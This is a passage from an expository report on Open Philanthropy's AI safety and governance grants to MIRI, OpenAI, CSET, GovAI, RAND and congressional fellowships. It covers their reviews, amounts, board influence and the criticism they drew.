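Soares was more hopeful about Open Philanthropy's own advisors. He gave a 45% chance that they would think "Inductive Coherence" was good progress by MIRI's standards, but only a 20% chance that they would think it was important for reducing AI risk. He would also have chosen the papers differently, counting the last two in the table as a single result and adding a paper on game theory, which he gave at least a 40% chance of impressing outsiders.

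MIRI had warned that unless reviewers had time for long discussions, they would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews of its papers were weak evidence against MIRI, but Open Philanthropy also had hardly any way to find out whether the research was good.

Some of the disagreement was about what the research was for. One reviewer complained that an algorithm would take far too long to run. Soares replied that MIRI was looking for a theory, not a practical program, and that no computer could run the existing theories of ideal reasoning at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to be so simple that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

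Soares traced most of the dispute to two deeper disagreements. Compared with the advisors, he thought that it would be harder to make a very capable AI system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of transformative AI came first. The evidence so far favors the advisors on the second point, since companies built today's leading systems with deep learning.

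In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable. But it pointed out that two of the papers the reviewers had dismissed led directly to logical induction. The method in "Inductive Coherence" followed logical relationships, so the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never added up to more than 1. The method in the other paper learned from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it would treat a distant digit as equally likely to be 3 or 5. The simple versions of these methods did not work together, but logical induction combined their advantages.

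### One favorable review and three larger grants

Open Philanthropy had planned to review MIRI in depth again after two years, and to continue its funding only if it saw a stronger case. Instead, it increased its support in October 2017 to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the earlier yearly rate. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. It had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

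On balance, its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of MIRI's research. One review mattered this much because, under hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy only needed to believe that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and a single well-qualified enthusiast made that easier. Earlier in 2017, Dewey had put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build safe AI at about 10%. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether it would, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow.

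Open Philanthropy also worried less about the signal its grant to MIRI would send, because it had by then made several other AI grants. This reason is unrelated to the quality of MIRI's work and suggests that the 2016 amount was low partly for appearances.

The next two grants came through the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. The first, made in February 2019, totaled $2,652,500 over two years, including money Open Philanthropy added that November. The second, in 2020, was MIRI's largest to date. MIRI (2020) expected it, together with the rest of the 2019 grant, to provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

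Open Philanthropy listed the 2020 grant at $7,703,750, while Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives $6,243,750. The $1.46 million difference was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to fund some of Open Philanthropy's grants. After legal charges against Delo, Open Philanthropy dropped the arrangement without receiving any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole amount, so the Good Ventures figure seems to reflect the original plan.

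A separate grant of $150,000 paid for stipends and guidance for programmers who wanted to move into AI safety. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI expected each programmer to need three to six months. Including this grant, the five total about $14.8 million, roughly half of what OpenAI received.

MIRI's leaders now put much of their effort into warning the public. *The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) predicted an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and said MIRI would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case in a bestselling book in September 2025. A year later, a post named after the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), offered 1,000 free copies to help spread the message. If MIRI's forecast is right, the world is probably heading for the situation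 in which the advisors of 2016 thought agent foundations would help least.

### The reasoning behind the OpenAI grant

OpenAI was a nonprofit founded in 2015, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. It approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it wished (Open Philanthropy 2017). Under the proposal, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work.

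Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It wanted to be close to a lab that was trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and was advancing the field. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If transformative AI came within 20 years, such a lab would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks.

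Open Philanthropy also thought a close relationship with OpenAI would be useful however AI developed, whereas a grant for one line of research would help only if that line turned out to matter. Because OpenAI had other large sources of money, Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the share of funding it would provide.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and push for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. OpenAI had at first stressed distributing AI widely, whereas Open Philanthropy thought labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreements with OpenAI but expected that some might arise.

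To investigate the grant, the staff visited OpenAI's office and talked to its leaders, people at other AI labs and safety groups, and their own technical advisors. They did not report commissioning outside reviews like those of MIRI's papers. This is understandable because the grant was not mainly for research, but it left outsiders with less to check.

The advisors were also less independent this time. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of them, Amodei and Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on the advisors' views in judging OpenAI to be a leading lab. Readers could take the disclosed ties into account, but they could not tell from the disclosure whether the decision would have been the same without them.

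Open Philanthropy set three questions for later:

- Had the partnership changed what OpenAI did, or what Open Philanthropy thought?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI research groups?
- How far did OpenAI's leaders agree with Open Philanthropy about the risks?

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. As of April 2024, its write-up of the grant included no such review, and it does not appear to have published one elsewhere. OpenAI remained a leading lab, which answers the second question, but only the first and third bear on whether the board seat was worth having.

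### Criticism of the grant

Some people thought the seat was cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. The writer Benjamin Ross Hoffman disagreed in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must be getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support for it as a safety-minded project. Donors and researchers might later take that support as a sign that experts approved of OpenAI.

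Readers objected that OpenAI already had money and famous founders and did not need the endorsement. One pointed out that the $1 billion had been pledged but not necessarily received, so $30 million might matter a good deal. Hoffman replied that this made things worse, because the grant would then expand an organization he thought increased the risks from AI.

Later critics have focused on that second possibility. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of a total of about $32 million. Critics argue that the money let OpenAI run more experiments and reach the results that attracted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Some also think the grant encouraged people worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, where their work may have sped up AI more than the money did.

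Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster progress was bad, other things being equal, because it left less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had done more harm than good. He thought it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. In any case, he added, much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

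Moskovitz saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started without the grant. He thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised money and created its for-profit company somewhat before 2019, or that its other donors would have given more. He recalled that Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, had offered the board seat as a friendly invitation rather than to bargain for money. Moskovitz also hoped that the grant had slowed AI progress slightly.

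His account draws on messages from the time and a conversation with Karnofsky, but he was defending a decision made with his own money. Such well-connected founders could plausibly have replaced the $30 million. If so, the grant did little to speed up AI, and its value depends on what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

### The effects of the board seat

Karnofsky left the board in the fall of 2021. OpenAI did not announce his departure at the time, and the exact date is unknown. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. According to Loeber, Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping her brother Dario start Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

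There is little public evidence of what Karnofsky did at OpenAI. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to establish what any one director changed, and that legal limits might prevent people from sharing more. Neither man appears to have named a decision that OpenAI made differently because of Karnofsky.

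The board faced at least one serious dispute while Karnofsky was a director. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a *New York Times* report that the scientist who left to form Anthropic had first gone to the board with other researchers and tried, unsuccessfully, to have Altman removed. Karnofsky was related by marriage to Dario Amodei, but it is not known what position he took.

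Loeber inferred that Karnofsky chose Helen Toner as his successor on OpenAI's board, but this is conjecture. Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee then working at Georgetown's CSET, joined the board in September 2021, shortly before Karnofsky's name disappeared from OpenAI's website. Karnofsky may have recommended her, but a reader of Loeber's timeline pointed out that the agreement on the seat had covered only three years, so he could not have insisted.

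In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Toner left the board after the dispute and, as Hetzner (2024) reported, later accused him of repeated dishonesty. Some people credit or blame the 2017 grant for the dismissal. That requires assuming that Karnofsky secured Toner's place on the board and that the board would have acted differently without her. Supporters have also credited the grant with OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, but Karnofsky had left the board well over a year earlier.

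In 2026, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. There is no evidence that the grant played any part in his appointment.

Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). He and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and in early 2025 they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit. In November 2026 he called on Anthropic and its rivals to "slow down and stop racing".

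## Georgetown's CSET and the grants for AI governance

Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board gave it some say in one lab, while governments could affect all of them. But Open Philanthropy often did not know what it wanted governments to do, a difficulty that Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, described in 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

### Policy goals that might do harm

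Muehlhauser was unsure whether a grant could achieve goals such as tighter regulation or faster AI progress, and also whether achieving them would be good. He called the second problem "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make an AI catastrophe less likely, or it might make one more likely by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth and calmer politics, or it might leave too little time to make AI safe.

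He illustrated it with two imaginary grants of $1 million each, measured in units of social benefit.

| | No effect | Gain of 100 units | Loss of 100 units | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of harm | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Some risk of harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

A grant's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For the first grant, that is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40. For the second, it is (0.4 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) = 20. The second grant is as likely to succeed as the first, and twice as likely to help as to harm, but its expected value is half as large. If its chance of harm rose to 40%, its expected value would be zero.

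A hits-based funder can accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that backfire. Muehlhauser ran into this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment research.

He still thought that one success could justify a lot of failures. His example was a study of the Soviet nuclear arsenal that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for in 1991. Ash Carter and his colleagues on the study briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter helped draft the law that followed. By 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later said the study had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators.

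Muehlhauser had no firm list of policy goals to pursue, so he concentrated on four kinds of work:

- research on how AI might develop and which policy goals would help, for example at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute;
- research and advocacy for the few goals that staff had come to favor, such as better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems are safe;
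- field-building, including scholarships and advice on policy careers;
- training and advice for governments and companies, for example from CSET.

He listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for governance, and estimated that 22 of them were almost entirely for that purpose. Fourteen of the 22 were made in 2020, but the largest was made in 2019.

### The launch of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, its first director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He had also worked in global health and was a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in 2018. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation in confidential conversations with defense, intelligence and policy leaders. It thought no one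 else combined his government experience with such concern about the risks of new technology.

The founding team included:

- Dewey Murdick, a data scientist who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security;
- William Hannas, formerly a China technology analyst at the CIA;
- Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity;
- Helen Toner, who had advised policymakers on AI while at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry in Beijing.

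Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* draws on *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, to make the case for the grant. Danzig thought that national security officials too often equated technological superiority with security. A country with the best weapons can still suffer an accident or be caught up in what Danzig called "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system rather than any one part, as the First World War did. Open Philanthropy feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority in AI would make accidents, arms races and hasty first strikes more likely. It expected officials to face growing demands to act on AI and wanted them to have good advice.

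CSET planned to track AI in other countries, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare staff and students for policy jobs. These goals avoided much of Muehlhauser's problem because they did not commit the funder to any particular law. But advice can also do harm if it is wrong or if officials use it in ways its authors did not intend.

### The risks Open Philanthropy named

Open Philanthropy worried that 2019 might be too early to give useful advice on advanced AI. CSET's paper on AI chips came out a year before semiconductor shortages were widely reported. CSET did find an audience, as the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI cited its research, though this does not prove that its advice was right. The commission's citations are weaker evidence of an audience than the others because Matheny was a member.

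A second fear was that CSET would draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too soon. There is no clear sign that it did. By 2023, however, researchers at other think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy were calling for the government to license companies that build advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had become more willing to support government action by 2025, when Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that governments "can and should" use many policy levers immediately. They remained skeptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks.

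The third risk was that Matheny might leave. Open Philanthropy said it would then have to reconsider its support. He was still director when it gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021. In March he joined the Biden White House, and Murdick later took over. That August, Open Philanthropy added $38,920,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. If Open Philanthropy did reconsider, it evidently decided in CSET's favor, but it does not appear to have published its reasons.

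The three grants total $101.9 million, which is consistent with CSET's statement that its total funding for 2019–2025 was more than $100 million. Press reports often give $97 million because they use the $42 million figure that CSET announced for the 2021 increase.

### CSET's work and funding since 2021

When CSET announced the increase, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. The center aimed to prepare people for policy jobs, and former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress.

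Much of CSET's recent work is about competition with China. In 2025 its researchers analyzed nearly 3,000 contract awards to identify the companies supplying AI to the Chinese military. They also testified to Congress on trade secrets and Chinese technology transfer. CSET (2026) reported that its work had directly informed the Pentagon's AI policies, but did not name a policy that had changed as a result.

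This emphasis fits awkwardly with the 2019 argument. CSET called its first spring symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", which sounds closer to pursuing superiority than to warning against it. But knowing what a rival can do may also prevent an arms race based on exaggerated fears. CSET has also kept working on safety. In 2025 it held a workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, and it planned more work on the most advanced models.

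Murdick left in 2025, and Toner became CSET's interim executive director on 2 September. She used the change of leadership to conduct a strategic review. The center was still publishing reports and recruiting a research lead in September 2026.

Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, may have stopped funding it. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor of $10 million or more, but doesn't include it among the donors for 2025, either under that name or as Coefficient Giving. The largest donors that year were Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, which each gave at least $1 million. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants may simply have run out, since CSET had expected the money to last until 2025. Those grants averaged nearly $15 million a year, which would be hard to replace.

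### GovAI, fellowships and RAND

The other governance grants were much smaller. Open Philanthropy began supporting GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, in 2017, when he was at Yale. Open Philanthropy funded GovAI at Oxford in 2020 and later gave it $2,537,600 over two years for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field.

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in government. It funded policy scholarships in 2020, and in January 2022 it put $2,869,940 into a Technology Policy Fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Fellows received training and mentoring, then worked full time on AI or biosecurity at congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks for six or 12 months, with a possible second term. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit, took over the program.

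Matheny became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, after leaving the White House in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million in October, both to spend at his discretion. Karnofsky was already on leave. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists what Matheny spent the money on: a technology policy training program, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a center for the study of China. A separate $14 million gift went to biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had called CSET dependent on Matheny, and its grants to RAND also relied largely on him.

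### Politico's charge and the replies

In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing system, had come directly from OpenAI.

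Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought talk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the leading companies from competitors. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon obscured where the money came from.

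Those named gave several answers:

- **Open Philanthropy's** spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied any financial motive and said the organization had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies most and so help smaller ones.
- **Moskovitz** promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.
- **Horizon's** director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program had no policy goals and did not select fellows for their views on AI risk.
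- **RAND and CSET** said that funders had no influence over their findings.
- **The Senate offices** that replied said that senators made the decisions or that senior aides supervised the fellows. An aide to Senator Todd Young said his fellow did little work on AI policy.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and federal agencies, as Lazzaro (2023) explained in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Like Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science funds congressional fellows.

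Moskovitz's promise makes personal profit an unlikely motive, but Raji's complaint about priorities does not depend on his motives. Zwetsloot's claim about selection is harder to accept in full. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said applicants did not need to hold any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy published the 2022 grant with the names of fellows and their hosts. But Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since then, and Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from it.

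The headline's "took over" was an exaggeration. By Lazzaro's figures, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, more than 20 times the cost of that year's fellowship. But a fellow inside a Senate office may have more influence than an outside lobbyist who costs the same.

### Access and changed policy

Most of the evidence in Politico's article is about access. Fellows sat in on a closed Senate forum on AI, and Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, said he had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. Neither fact shows that anyone changed a bill. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow permanently, which suggests the fellow was useful, but most of that person's work had been on a law about semiconductors and science funding.

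President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, is better evidence of changed policy. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, cited a Politico report, published after the order, that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. He added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony in September 2023. Cruz fiercely opposed the order, but readers can check this claim because both the testimony and the order are public. RAND agreed that it had helped, though its spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. He defended the work as part of RAND's job of conducting and sharing research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive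 Order* (2023).

RAND therefore probably affected the order's text, but it is less certain that Open Philanthropy's money did. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so officials might have asked for their help even without the money. The effect was short-lived, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

CSET is also linked to the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. While at the White House, Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university, according to documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. CSET may have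 helped prepare him for the job, but he was already an established scholar when it opened.

Muehlhauser, writing online as lukeprog, later listed the chip controls among developments that arguably made concrete progress on the worst AI risks. He credited dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly out of public view. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen also thought it very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries.

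The chip controls raise the worry about superiority and the problem of sign uncertainty again. A lead over China could give American companies time to make their systems safe. The controls could also convince China that it is in a race and must build its own chips as fast as possible. A CSET analyst said in November 2025 that controls on chipmaking equipment were still holding China back significantly, but that doesn't show whether they make a catastrophe less likely.
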